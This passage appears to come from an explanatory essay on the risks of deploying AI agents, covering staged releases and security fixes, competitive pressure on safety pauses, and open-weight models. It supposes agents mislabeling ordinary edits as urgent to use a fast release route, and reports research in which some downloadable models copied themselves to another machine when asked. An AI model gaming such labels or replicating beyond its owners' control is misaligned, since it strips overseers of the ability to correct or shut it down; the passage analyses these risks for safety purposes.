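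Caution can also delay security fixes. If the invented company sent a fix through its staged release, 900 agents would wait 14 days for it. If attackers had a 1% chance of exploiting the hole each day, their chance over the whole wait would be about 13%. The company could give urgent fixes a faster route, but agents might then label ordinary edits as urgent. It would be safer to reserve the fast route for changes that only remove permissions, or that restore an approved version which still passes the tests. Fixes that need new code would still have to wait.

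Competition makes all of these drawbacks harder to accept. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, but only among the companies that follow them.

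They would also have little effect on models that anyone can download. Pan and colleagues tested 32 such models in their own harness, and 11 could create a separate, working copy of themselves on another machine. The smallest of these had 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. The researchers had asked for the copies and given the models access to the machine, so the result doesn't show that the models tend to copy themselves unprompted.

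Pan and colleagues point out that an agent running on a rented model depends on the supplier's server, so a copy of that agent stops working when the supplier shuts the server down. A supplier can't stop a downloaded model this way. If the model's developer finds a fault and publishes a safer version, the old copies keep working, and their owners may never install the replacement.

A careful company that runs its own copy of downloaded weights can keep the exact version it approved for as long as it likes. The invented company can't count on this, because its supplier may retire an old model before anyone discovers that the new one is worse.
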